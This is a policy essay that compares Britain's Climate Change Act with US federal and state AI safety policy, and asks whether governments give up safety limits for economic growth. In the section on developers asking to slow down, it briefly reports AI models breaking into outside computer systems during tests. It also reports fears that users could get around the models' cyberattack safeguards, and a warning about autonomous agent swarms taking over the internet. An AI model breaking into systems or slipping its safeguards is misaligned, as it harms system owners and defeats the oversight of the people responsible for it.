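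Voters today cannot punish a minister for missing a target in 2050, so section 4 of the *Climate Change Act 2008* divides the intervening years into five-year carbon budgets, each of which caps total emissions. The government must set the budgets and keep within them. The first, for 2008 to 2012, allowed 3,018 million tonnes of greenhouse gases, or about 604 million a year. The seventh, for 2038 to 2042, allows 535 million, or 107 million a year. Because each cap covers five years, the country can make up for a cold winter in a milder year. The government sets each budget about twelve years before it starts, which gives companies time to plan, but the ministers who set a budget seldom have to meet it.

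An independent body, the Climate Change Committee, recommends the level of each carbon budget. Ministers may choose a different level, and both Houses of Parliament must then approve it, according to ECIU's *Analysis*. The *Climate Change Act 2008* requires ministers to publish their reasons if they depart from the committee's advice on the 2050 target. It also requires them to publish policies for meeting the budgets. The committee reports to Parliament on progress every year, and the government must reply.

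The Act sets no fine for missing a carbon budget, but a government that exceeds one has to propose ways to make up the excess later. Campaigners persuaded the High Court in 2022 and again in 2024 that the government's plans for meeting its budgets were unlawful, and ministers had to write a new plan after the second ruling. But the Act binds only ministers, and Parliament can repeal it by a simple majority, like almost any other British law.

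### Half the emissions, a much larger economy

British emissions were 407 million tonnes in 2025, 50% below the 1990 level, according to the Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026). Over roughly the same period, GDP grew by about 80% after inflation. Economists call this decoupling, meaning that output grows while the harm that used to come with it falls. On these figures, emissions per pound of output fell by about 72%.

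Britain's emissions fell by less than a fifth between 1990 and 2008, and most of the reduction came after the Act. Britain has met all three carbon budgets that have ended, helped by the 2008 recession and the pandemic, which reduced industrial activity and air travel.

Electricity supply accounts for almost half of the reduction in emissions since 2008. Coal still generated about 39% of Britain's electricity in 2012, but gas, wind and other sources replaced it, and the last coal-fired power station closed in September 2024.

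Factory closures also reduced emissions, which fell by about 7.5 million tonnes in 2025. Carbon Brief's *CCC* (2026) reports a fall of 3.2 million tonnes in iron and steel, mostly because the blast furnaces at Port Talbot in Wales had shut, and 0.9 million in oil refining, mostly because two refineries had closed. Together these equal more than half of the net reduction. Port Talbot is to reopen with an electric furnace, which will make steel with far lower emissions, but the refineries have no such replacement.

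### Emissions from imported goods

The official figures cover emissions from British territory, ships and flights. If a British steelworks that emits two million tonnes a year closes, and builders import the same steel from a foreign plant that emits just as much, Britain's official emissions fall by two million tonnes a year, but global emissions stay the same. Consumption accounts avoid this by counting the emissions in the country where people use the steel.

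By that measure Britain has done much less well. NEB's *Claim*, a campaign briefing, puts the fall in emissions since 1990 at around 20% once imports, aviation and shipping are included. The committee's figure of 50% already includes aviation and shipping, so almost all of the difference must come from trade.

| Since 1990 | Total emissions | Emissions per pound of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Produced by Britain | −50% | −72% |
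| Caused by British consumption | about −20% | about −56% |

The consumption figure is less certain, because analysts have to estimate how much fuel foreign factories burned to make each kind of product. But even on this measure emissions fell while the economy grew, so decoupling is real. Decoupling is slower on this measure, at about 0.6% a year, and British policy accounts for less of it, because emissions from British consumption also fall when China builds cleaner power stations.

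The consumption figures also make the Act a weaker test of whether a government will sacrifice growth, because a country whose heavy industry is already shrinking can easily meet a cap on domestic emissions. Britain's heavy industry began to decline well before the Act passed in 2008, though critics argue that climate policy has hastened the decline by raising energy prices.

### Why coal went first

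A carbon tax caused much of the decline in Britain's coal power; the Act itself closed no power stations. From 2015 the Treasury charged generators £18 for each tonne of carbon dioxide, on top of the price they paid in the European carbon market. A coal plant emits roughly 0.9 tonnes for every megawatt-hour of electricity and a gas plant about 0.4, so the tax added about £16 to the cost of a megawatt-hour from coal and £7 to one from gas. That £9 difference was large when a megawatt-hour sold for around £40. Coal's share of generation fell from 39% in 2012 to 9% in 2016.

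The tax worked quickly because the gas plants already existed. Customers got the same electricity and didn't have to buy anything new. The government also guaranteed prices for wind farms, whose costs then fell steeply.

The Act achieved far less where replacements were expensive or inconvenient. Fewer than 2% of British homes have a heat pump, and emissions from farming have barely changed in recent years. Emissions from road transport, now the largest source, rose by 2.7% in 2025. In the United States, coal's share of electricity fell from nearly half in 2008 to less than a fifth without any binding national limit on emissions, mainly because gas became cheap. Much of Britain's success would therefore probably have happened without the Act, though perhaps later and less completely.

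The law's design still made a difference. The government's October 2025 plan meets the sixth carbon budget, for 2033 to 2037, which the Act makes legally binding, but falls short of Britain's international pledge to cut emissions by 68% by 2030, which the Act does not enforce. This suggests that a legal duty makes ministers take a target more seriously, though it may also encourage optimistic accounting. The plan relies on machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air or from chimneys for 17% of its reductions between 2031 and 2037, and the Climate Change Committee found little detail on how the government would get them built.

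An AI safety rule would be similarly easy to keep if developers had a safer method that worked as well and cost about the same.

### A third runway at Heathrow

Flying has no equivalent of the gas plant. Aviation emissions have more than doubled since 1990, according to the Climate Change Committee's *Advice to the UK Government on proposed Heathrow Airport expansion*, published in September 2026. International flights do not formally count towards the carbon budgets until 2033, although earlier budgets left room for their emissions.

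The Act has obstructed a third runway at Heathrow before. In 2010 the High Court found the Labour government's approval untenable, and ministers had to reconsider it in light of the Act (Ames, *“Should” still does not mean “yes”*, 2026). In January 2025 another Labour chancellor, Rachel Reeves, invited new proposals for the runway. The Climate Change Committee had already suggested limiting airport expansion. When the BBC asked about the committee's advice, the transport department answered that the runway was a step towards "unlocking growth" (BBC, *Ministers yet to seek climate advice on Heathrow expansion*). The Department for Transport's *Letter to the Climate Change Committee* (2025), sent ten months after Reeves's invitation, refers to her promise to consult the committee on "how" expansion could fit the climate targets, but apparently not on whether it should happen.

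The Department for Transport's *Draft Heathrow Expansion National Policy Statement* (2026) would classify the runway as "Critical National Growth Infrastructure", subject to tests on growth, climate, air quality and noise. The committee replied that expansion could fit the carbon budgets only if the government legislated to make airlines eliminate their emissions by 2050 or pay to have any remaining emissions removed from the air. Under current policy, aviation emissions would not fall by 2050 even without the runway.

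According to the Transport Committee's *Heathrow expansion* (2026), the government's own modelling predicted a "relatively modest" gain in GDP from the expansion, much less than earlier studies had. The MPs on the committee also said that the government was failing its climate test. Ministers are pressing for an exception in the name of growth, although their own modelling predicts little of it. They don't have the exception yet, because the House of Commons still has to vote on the policy and the developer needs planning consent.

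The government has also yet to decide whether to approve the Rosebank oilfield, off Shetland. Dozens of Labour MPs warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that approval would "permanently damage" Britain's climate credentials, as McKeon (2026) reports in *Labour MPs warn Burnham not to approve Rosebank oil field*. On 3 December Burnham said only that he would decide soon, according to PoliticsHome's *Government Taking 'Extra Time' To Get Rosebank Decision Right, Says PM* (2026). The carbon budgets offer him limited guidance, since they cover emissions from extracting the oil but not from burning what Britain exports.

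### The parties fall out

The 2008 agreement lasted through five prime ministers and a change of governing party. A Conservative government adopted net zero in 2019, and the sixth carbon budget passed in 2021 without a full debate in the Commons. The first serious retreat came in 2023, when Rishi Sunak postponed a ban on new petrol cars from 2030 to 2035, citing the cost to families. He did not amend the Act, and Labour later restored the 2030 date.

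In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act, citing growth and cheaper energy as her priorities. Ward disputed her case in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act* (2025). In June 2026 the Commons approved the seventh carbon budget by 329 votes to 93. TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026) shows that every vote cast by Conservative and Reform UK MPs was against it. UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026) records that a day earlier the House of Lords had voted 61–60 to regret that the budget would cause "lower economic growth", though the motion had no legal force.

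Badenoch has since made it harder for her party to change its mind about repeal. On 27 November 2026 she announced that all Conservative candidates at the next general election must agree to support it, as Self (2026) reports in *Badenoch orders Tory candidates to sign ‘covenant’ on leaving ECHR*. The rule also covers sitting MPs.

Growth is part of her argument, but rivalry on the right explains the timing at least as well. Reform UK had been taking Conservative voters while campaigning against net zero. Earlier Conservative governments had kept the Act through years of slow growth.

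### What the British case says about growth

Almost the whole economy relied on fossil fuels when the Act passed, but replacing them puts only a small part of national output at risk. In 2025 the Climate Change Committee estimated that the net cost of reaching net zero would average about 0.2% of GDP a year until 2050. Critics think this estimate is too low, partly because it depends on clean technology continuing to get cheaper.

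The government uses economic growth to justify both its net zero policy and the runway. Katie White, the climate minister who presented the seventh carbon budget, told MPs that staying on the path to net zero was better for growth than abandoning it, according to Westminster Brief (2026).

Parliament has strengthened the Act's main target and never weakened it, but the policies for meeting it have become weaker. Under the October 2025 plan, emissions from transport and buildings are expected to fall more slowly than under the previous government's plan. The committee estimates that Britain will miss its 2030 pledge by 64 million tonnes even if every policy it considers reasonably credible works.

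The limit survived in large part because replacements for coal were cheap, heavy industry had declined and the coal lobby was weak. Its survival shows that a democracy in economic trouble can adopt and keep a binding limit, but it is weak evidence of what happens when the limit is expensive. A repeal would be a better test. Badenoch accepts that "we need to do something to tackle climate change", so if she wins and repeals the Act for the sake of growth, without evidence that the danger has fallen, she would be subordinating climate protection to growth.

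## United States federal AI policy

Most of the leading AI developers are based in the United States, where no federal law requires them to test a model before releasing it. AI spending also accounts for a large part of the country's economic growth. David Sacks, the former Trump adviser, has argued that this spending is a reason not to slow the technology down. His argument relies on a figure for AI's share of growth, which ranges from about a third to three-quarters for the same three months, depending on how it is calculated.

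### How a data centre counts towards GDP

GDP measures what a country produces, but statisticians usually calculate it from spending, by adding consumption, investment, government purchases and exports, then subtracting imports. Suppose an American company spends $10 billion on a data centre, of which $6 billion buys servers from Taiwan and $4 billion pays American builders, electricians and engineers. Investment rises by $10 billion and imports rise by $6 billion, so GDP rises by $4 billion, the part Americans produced. Subtracting imports only removes the foreign production that was counted in investment. Buying servers abroad therefore doesn't reduce American output, although journalists often call the imports a "drag" on growth.

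The adjustment is large because the United States makes little of the equipment. AI-related products made up 23% of American imports in 2025, up from 15% in 2023, according to research by the economist Michael Waugh cited in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*.

Growth also depends on how much spending changes, and not on how much of it there is. The table follows an invented economy with a GDP of about 1,000, where imports make up three-fifths of AI investment:

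| Year | AI investment | Imports within it | Contribution to growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 12 | – |
| 2 | 30 | 18 | +0.4 |
| 3 | 30 | 18 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 12 | −0.4 |

If companies build as many data centres in year 3 as in year 2, AI adds nothing to growth in year 3. For AI to keep supplying the same share of growth, investment must keep rising by large amounts. A safety rule that held spending level for a year would therefore eliminate AI's contribution to growth, even if construction continued at the same pace.

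### From 75% to 35%

On 3 May 2026 Sacks wrote that AI had been "75% of GDP growth" in the first quarter. Bove shows how to arrive at that figure. Official statistics at the time put growth at an annual rate of 2.0%. Rising investment in information-processing equipment, software, and research and development contributed 1.52 percentage points of that, or 76%.

By the same method, consumer spending contributed 1.08 points, or 54% of growth. The two shares add up to 130%. They can exceed 100% because both include spending on imports, which statisticians subtract separately.

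In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) try to estimate how much AI adds to US GDP growth, net of imports. They add up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities, and computers and related equipment. Each contribution is roughly the category's share of GDP multiplied by its annualised growth rate, so a category that makes up 2% of GDP and grows by 30% contributes 0.6 percentage points. They then subtract net imports of computers and parts. Trade statistics don't distinguish data-centre servers from students' laptops, so the economists count only a fraction of these imports, based on how much of the country's trade is in capital goods as opposed to consumer goods.

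Axios reports their results for two quarters. The top row for early 2026 is the sum of the two figures below it without the minus sign:

| Percentage points of annualised growth | Last quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related investment, before imports | 0.75 | 1.18 |
| Net imports of computers and parts | −0.61 | −0.45 |
| Import-adjusted contribution | 0.14 | 0.73 |

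By the time of their note, statisticians had revised first-quarter growth to 2.1%, so the economists' 0.73 points from AI investment made up about 35% of it. Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* (2026) gives the same economists' estimate as 0.63 points out of 1.6, or 39%, apparently using an earlier GDP figure. On either version, Sacks's share is about twice as large as it should be. Imports account for a little over half of the gap between his 1.52 points and the economists' 0.73. Most of the rest arises because he counted research and development, which includes a great deal that has little to do with AI, such as drug trials.

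The late-2025 figure should worry anyone who wants to base policy on figures like it. Companies were spending heavily on AI hardware in those months, but almost all of the effect on GDP disappeared once imports were subtracted.

In September 2025 the Harvard economist Jason Furman, who had chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, reported that information-processing equipment and software made up only 4% of GDP but accounted for 92% of its growth in the first half of that year. Without them, he calculated, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1%. The 92% figure does not subtract imports either, and it is high partly because the rest of the economy was so weak. When total growth is close to zero, almost any expanding industry will account for most of it.

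Furman warned against concluding that the economy would not have grown without AI. Data centres compete with other businesses for credit and electricity, so interest rates and power prices would probably have been lower without the boom. He guessed very roughly that other sectors might then have made up about half of the lost growth.

Other omissions make the Federal Reserve economists' estimate too low. Econbrowser calls it a "mechanical decomposition" because it leaves out the extra spending by people whose shares have gone up and any efficiency gains among firms that use AI. Those efficiency gains seem to be small so far. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) reports that 37% of American workers were using generative AI by August 2025. But Soto and colleagues found that productivity trends had stayed fairly steady in both the industries most exposed to AI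 and those least exposed. They describe an economy in a "buildout phase". For now, then, American growth depends more on building data centres than on using AI.

The effect of share prices could be much bigger, especially in a crash. If investment in equipment and software fell by 25% from the level Furman described, demand would drop by 1% of GDP, although foreign suppliers would bear much of that. Shareholders would also feel poorer and spend less. The end of the boom could do far more damage than AI's contribution in a normal quarter suggests.

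### Sacks in office and afterwards

Sacks made the growth argument well before his 75% figure. In November 2025, while still Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, he cited a Wall Street Journal article that attributed half of GDP growth to AI-related investment. "A reversal would risk recession," he wrote on X. "We can't afford to go backwards." Near the end of his time in the post, he told technology executives and lawmakers at a meeting that slowing AI was a bad idea because of "all the damage that would do to our economic growth", Bove reports.

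He stepped down in March 2026. He made his most sweeping statement in the May post, after leaving the job: "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy". It isn't government policy, though he stayed close enough to the White House that Axios again described him as a Trump AI adviser that September.

The November claim is stronger, because a sudden reversal of investment might well cause a recession, for the reasons just given. The May claim is wrong even by its own figures. If AI supplied 75% of growth, the other 25% would have continued without it, and even an economy with no growth keeps producing. After adjusting for imports, about two-thirds of the growth came from sources other than AI investment.

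Sacks also treated AI progress and AI investment as the same thing. The GDP figures record spending on data centres, software and machines. If a rule made a developer spend three extra months testing a model before release, the builders would keep working and the computers would keep running. Growth would be in danger only if investors decided that the rule made future data centres unprofitable and cancelled them. This is Block's argument about business confidence, and it might apply to a long pause, but it is much harder to believe that a reporting requirement would have this effect.

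Sacks's own statements in early November 2025 also suggest this. After an OpenAI executive suggested that the government might guarantee some of the borrowing for data centres, Sacks replied that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He wrote that the country had at least five major frontier developers and that if one failed, others would take its place. If he was right, a rule that delayed one company's model would do the economy very little harm.

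### Revoking Biden's order

In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies training the largest models tell the government about them and share their safety test results. This was the closest thing to a binding federal safety rule for frontier models, but it did not require any particular test or give officials the power to stop a release.

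Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, and signed a replacement three days later. In that replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), he demanded AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and revoked other policies that stood in the industry's way. The new policy, as the Benton Institute reproduces it, was to maintain America's "dominance" in AI to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security.

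The repeal of Biden's AI order is hard to attribute to dependence on AI-led growth. The calculations that attributed most of American growth to AI came months later. The Republican platform had already promised the repeal in July 2024, on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". That promise reflected hopes of future growth, but also an ideological objection that would have applied even if AI had contributed nothing to GDP.

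The Action Plan of July 2025 put the new policy into practice. The government's summary, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, describes a race in which the country with the largest AI industry "will set the global standards and reap broad economic and security benefits". The plan directed agencies to find and remove regulations that held AI back. It also recommended research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and government evaluations of frontier models for threats to national security. The administration thus still supported testing, but wanted companies to take part voluntarily.

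### Overriding the states

With no federal law on AI safety, several states had begun to write their own. Pre-emption, the overriding of state law by federal law, became the main dispute in Washington. House Republicans first tried to impose a ten-year ban on states enforcing AI laws, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1.

On 11 December 2025, Trump issued an executive order on state AI laws. The order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens with the claim that leadership in AI will promote "national and economic security and dominance". An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with burdensome ones, and asked his advisers to draft a federal law to replace them.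 The federal standard was to be "minimally burdensome", according to the law firm Moore & Van Allen's *President Trump Takes Aim at State Artificial Intelligence Regulation with Limited Exceptions*. States could keep their rules on child safety, on data centres and on their own use of AI.

The Trump administration argued that replacing many state AI laws with one federal law would save money, which it can do without making anyone less safe. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House summary of the administration's record, criticizes an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime". But if the administration had objected only to inconsistency, it could have proposed making the strictest state law national. Trump instead asked for the lightest standard, and he gave no evidence that the dangers the state laws address had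 decreased.

The effect of pre-emption depends on its terms, as bills since drafted in Congress show. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed to override state laws for three years. A safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Senators negotiated a much tougher draft in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that this draft would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies (a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions) and let the federal government block unsafe models. Pre-emption on those terms would strengthen the rules for developers in most of the country.

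### Ninety days, then thirty

The administration came closest to reintroducing federal oversight in the spring of 2026, when officials drafted an order on AI and cyberattacks. Under the draft, the government would invite companies to give it access to their most advanced models 90 days before public release. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May in front of technology executives, but he cancelled the event. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead, Newsday reported.

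Trump signed a weaker version of the AI executive order without a ceremony on 2 June. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the order shortened the period to 30 days after the industry complained about overregulation. Participation is voluntary. According to The Washington Times (2026), the text also forbids interpreting the order as a licensing requirement.

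Reducing officials' access to a model from 90 days to 30 was a weakening under the definition of subordination, but GDP is an unlikely reason for it. Companies would have built the same data centres either way. They could also have given officials access while still running their own tests, so the longer period need not have delayed a release. Competition between developers and rivalry with China both explain the decision better than growth does. Two months could matter more to a developer trying to release a model before its competitors, or to a president who measures his country's lead over China in months. The companies had complained, and Trump mentioned the lead.

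According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), the administration suspended Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 less than two weeks later, and the suspension lasted a couple of weeks. Officials feared that users could get around the safeguards that stopped the models from helping with cyberattacks. They had no AI safety law to use, so they had to rely on export-control law, which Congress wrote to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands.

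### The developers ask to slow down

By September several companies had disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems during tests. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay warning that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of autonomous agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He wanted the top developers to stop competing for the lead, accept outside scrutiny and slow down together. Since he did not think one company could usefully do this alone, he asked democratic governments to coordinate safety standards and negotiate with authoritarian governments, including China's.

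Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated that they agreed. Much of the industry was now asking for restraint, even though its importance to growth was supposed to make restraint too expensive.

Trump refused. He gave several reasons within a few days, and they don't all fit together:

- The United States had to stay ahead of China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said on a trip to Ireland.
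- Strong regulation would drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", and he wondered aloud when the leaders of any industry had ever asked for such a thing.
- The danger was "a hoax". He said this in a live telephone call to a conference where Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was speaking.
- The only safeguard the country needed was a strong and intelligent president.

Sacks accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would protect established companies from new competitors. He argued that if developers were frightened of their own models, they could slow down without anyone's permission. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, agreed that the companies could slow down without Congress, but said he would recall the House to vote if someone had a solution (Basu, 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis*).

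Sacks's suspicion has some basis, since established companies often benefit from rules that a start-up can't afford to follow. But his remedy doesn't address Amodei's problem. If one developer pauses for six months and the others carry on, another company releases the dangerous model at about the same time, and the developer that paused loses customers. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) describes how strong the pressure to keep up is. Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, and they will have to outdo their competitors to earn a profit on it. A rule that applies to every developer removes the competitive disadvantage of pausing.

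Not all Republicans sided with Trump. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said Amodei had convinced him that development must slow down. John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a plan to make companies test for and report catastrophic risks. On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for violators. Any of these measures would have needed Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

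### A "morally binding" accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump brought the heads of the industry to the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to adopt it.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of checks that companies should put in place:

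1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use. They should cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and make sure that models don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing.
4. A committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems.

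On paper this goes further than Biden's order, which had no outside auditor. But Biden's order was binding, while this one creates no legal duties, so a company that breaks its promise by skipping the audit can't be fined. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Amodei called the accord "a start", according to Basu. Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". The accord leaves out the main request of the 12 September essay, because nothing in it slows anyone down. By early December Congress had passed none of the bills described here.

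### China or growth?

Trump talks about China much more than about GDP, but growth could still be a motive, because his officials treat winning the AI race and getting rich as nearly the same thing. The Action Plan promises economic and security benefits together. Speeches can't show which motive is behind a policy that serves both, so the useful evidence comes from decisions where the two conflict.

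Exports are one case where the goals of staying ahead of China and earning income conflict, because selling China advanced AI chips brings in money but could help it catch up. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, on condition that the US government received 25% of the proceeds. Supporters defended the decision in terms of rivalry, arguing that it would keep Chinese companies reliant on American technology. Even so, the decision is some evidence against the view that beating China comes before everything else.

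The suspension of Anthropic's models is evidence to the contrary, because the government gave up an American company's sales for the sake of security. But two weeks without two models would hardly show in the national accounts, so the episode shows that Trump would accept a tiny loss, not whether he would accept a large one.

Trade policy is weaker evidence. Axios notes that the administration has exempted many imported data-centre parts from its broad tariffs. Trump is strongly attached to tariffs, so the exemption suggests he wants the data centres very much, but he could want them for either reason.

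A limit on AI that also bound China would be the clearest test of whether rivalry or growth is the main obstacle, as it would have been with the Kyoto Protocol. If China offered a limit that American inspectors could verify and Trump still objected, growth would be the more likely obstacle. Amodei's proposal included talks with China, and Trump answered by repeating that America was ahead. This is only weak evidence that rivalry isn't the whole explanation, since Trump may have thought that China would cheat.

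Internal records would also help show whether officials were driven by fear for growth or by rivalry with China. Officials who feared for growth would presumably have asked government economists how much a slowdown or a testing rule would cost, as the House did with the Kyoto Protocol. If the files contain only comparisons of American and Chinese models, that would favour rivalry as the explanation. Trump gave no public estimate of what the developers' requests would cost.

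### The four questions for Washington

AI investment accounted for about a third of American growth in early 2026, after subtracting imports, and very little in late 2025. The disputed rules put only a fraction of that contribution at risk. Companies could have kept reporting their tests to the government, as Biden required, without building fewer data centres. A coordinated slowdown, however, might well have led investors to cancel some data centres, because companies are building many of them for the next generation of models.

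Officials gave growth as a reason, and Sacks did so more bluntly than anyone in the climate cases. His most quoted line came after he left office, but he made the same argument in public and to lawmakers while he held the post. Trump usually cites China first and prosperity second.

The federal government dropped a binding requirement to report safety tests, cut the planned period of early access to new models from 90 days to 30, and declined a slowdown. Its current measures, the June order and the September accord, are voluntary. It can still block a model through export controls, a power it has used once against American developers, for security reasons.

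Other explanations fit most of these decisions at least as well as growth does. Ideology and an election promise explain the revocation of Biden's order. Rivalry with China or pressure from companies explains the 30 days. Lobbying explains the September refusal poorly, because the heads of the leading laboratories wanted the opposite, although Nvidia, which sells them their chips, did not. Trump's stated disbelief in the danger may explain the refusal better. That disbelief doesn't amount to a new assessment of the risk, since he offered no evidence for it and the latest incidents were evidence against it.

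The December 2025 order against state AI laws is the best candidate for a case in which safety rules were subordinated to growth. Trump issued it less than three weeks after Sacks warned of a recession, his administration justified it by the cost of compliance, and nobody claimed that the risks had fallen. But the administration also justified the order as a way to secure American dominance in AI, and the order could not by itself repeal any state law.

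## AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois

California had just passed a law regulating frontier AI developers, and New York was about to pass one, when Trump issued an order against state AI laws in December 2025. Illinois passed its own law in July 2026 despite the order.

California is the strongest test of the claim that governments that depend on AI avoid regulating it, because Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters there and the state taxes their employees and many of their investors. It was the first state to pass an AI safety law, which counts against the claim. But the law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed, SB 53, is much weaker than SB 1047, which he had vetoed a year earlier.

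### How share prices reach California's budget

Technology companies pay many of their employees partly in shares. Employees owe income tax on the shares when they receive them, based on that day's price. Suppose an engineer in California receives 1,000 shares and pays state tax at 10%. If the price is $100, the state gets $10,000. If the price doubles before she receives them, the state gets $20,000 for the same work.

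The Legislative Analyst's Office, which gives California's lawmakers nonpartisan budget advice, estimates this revenue from company accounts. In 2025, tax on stock pay at large technology companies made up about 10% of the income tax that employers withheld, or roughly $10 billion. The share had been about the same in 2024 and just over 6% three years earlier, according to CalMatters (2026). By December 2026 it was about 13%, or $14 billion a year from ten companies, according to the office's *California Economy and Taxes* (2026). That $14 billion is about 6% of the $238 billion in total revenue that the office's *Initial Comments on the Governor's May Revision* (2026) projected for 2026–27.

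Not all of the $14 billion depends on AI, since companies such as Apple and Meta also make money from phones and advertising. But the figure leaves out Anthropic, whose stock market flotation brought the state about $1 billion in November 2026. It also leaves out investors. The California Department of Finance estimated that people realised $287 billion in taxable capital gains in 2025, $64 billion more than it had forecast.

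California's budget has come to depend on AI revenue. In May 2026 the Legislative Analyst's Office expected the state's three largest taxes to bring in $25 billion more over three budget years than the governor's January budget had assumed, almost entirely because of enthusiasm about AI and the stock market. Newsom's last budget relied on AI revenue to put off major cuts to health care (Yu, *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms*, 2026). His successor, Xavier Becerra, can expect a deficit of $2 billion at the end of 2027–28 and about $15 billion at the end of the following year. If the stock market crashes in 2027, the annual deficit could reach $35 billion. *The 2027-28 Budget* (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026) warns that reserves and borrowing could not cover shortfalls on that scale, so the state would almost certainly have to cut services or raise taxes.

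California meets the earlier definition of growth dependence because it cannot keep paying for everything it has promised unless the boom continues. The boom has also brought few jobs. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2026-27 Budget* (2025) found no growth in payroll employment in 2025, while income tax receipts grew at double-digit rates. The office expected $11.1 billion more revenue than the budget enacted in June 2025 had assumed, but constitutional rules committed $10.4 billion of that to schools, reserves and debt payments, leaving lawmakers little new money to allocate.

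A safety law would threaten this revenue mainly by lowering share prices. If the ten companies' shares fell by 1%, the state would lose about $140 million a year in tax on stock pay. A requirement to publish a safety plan seems unlikely to lower Google's share price by even that much. A law that let the state keep Google's models off the market might.

### SB 1047 and SB 53, duty by duty

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills. SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training a model, a developer had to secure its systems and be able to shut the model down completely, according to Inside Global Tech. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

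| Duty | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write one before training, publish it and follow it | Publish one and follow it |
| Shutdown | Be able to shut down the whole model | None |
| Risk assessment | Assess the model and take reasonable precautions before release | Publish a summary of any assessment by the time of release |
| Release | No release if the risk of catastrophe is unreasonable | No restriction |
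| Outside audit | Every year | None, but disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Computing providers | Check who is training large models | None |
| Regulator | A new Board of Frontier Models | No new body; reports go to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected if their job is to manage serious risks |
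| Fines | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | Up to $1 million |

Most of the SB 1047 column comes from *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July hearing, and from AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The fines come from *Guide to SB 1047* by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. They would have applied once a violation had led to harm. For a model that took $200 million of computation to train, they would have been $20 million and then $60 million.

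On the scale from disclosure to a pause, SB 1047 went as far as compulsory testing, and its ban on unreasonably risky releases was close to a power to block them. SB 53 goes only as far as disclosure and incident reporting, but a developer breaks the law if it doesn't follow the safety plan it publishes. This gives companies a reason to promise little. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which matters because a company may use a powerful model for months before selling it.

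### Why Newsom vetoed one and signed the other

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom mainly objected that the bill covered only the largest models. He wrote that smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give people "a false sense of security" about the state's control of AI. He also objected that it ignored whether a company used its model in a risky setting, and that it lacked a basis in evidence. As a secondary reason, he feared "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good". He did not mention tax revenue or economic growth, though he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

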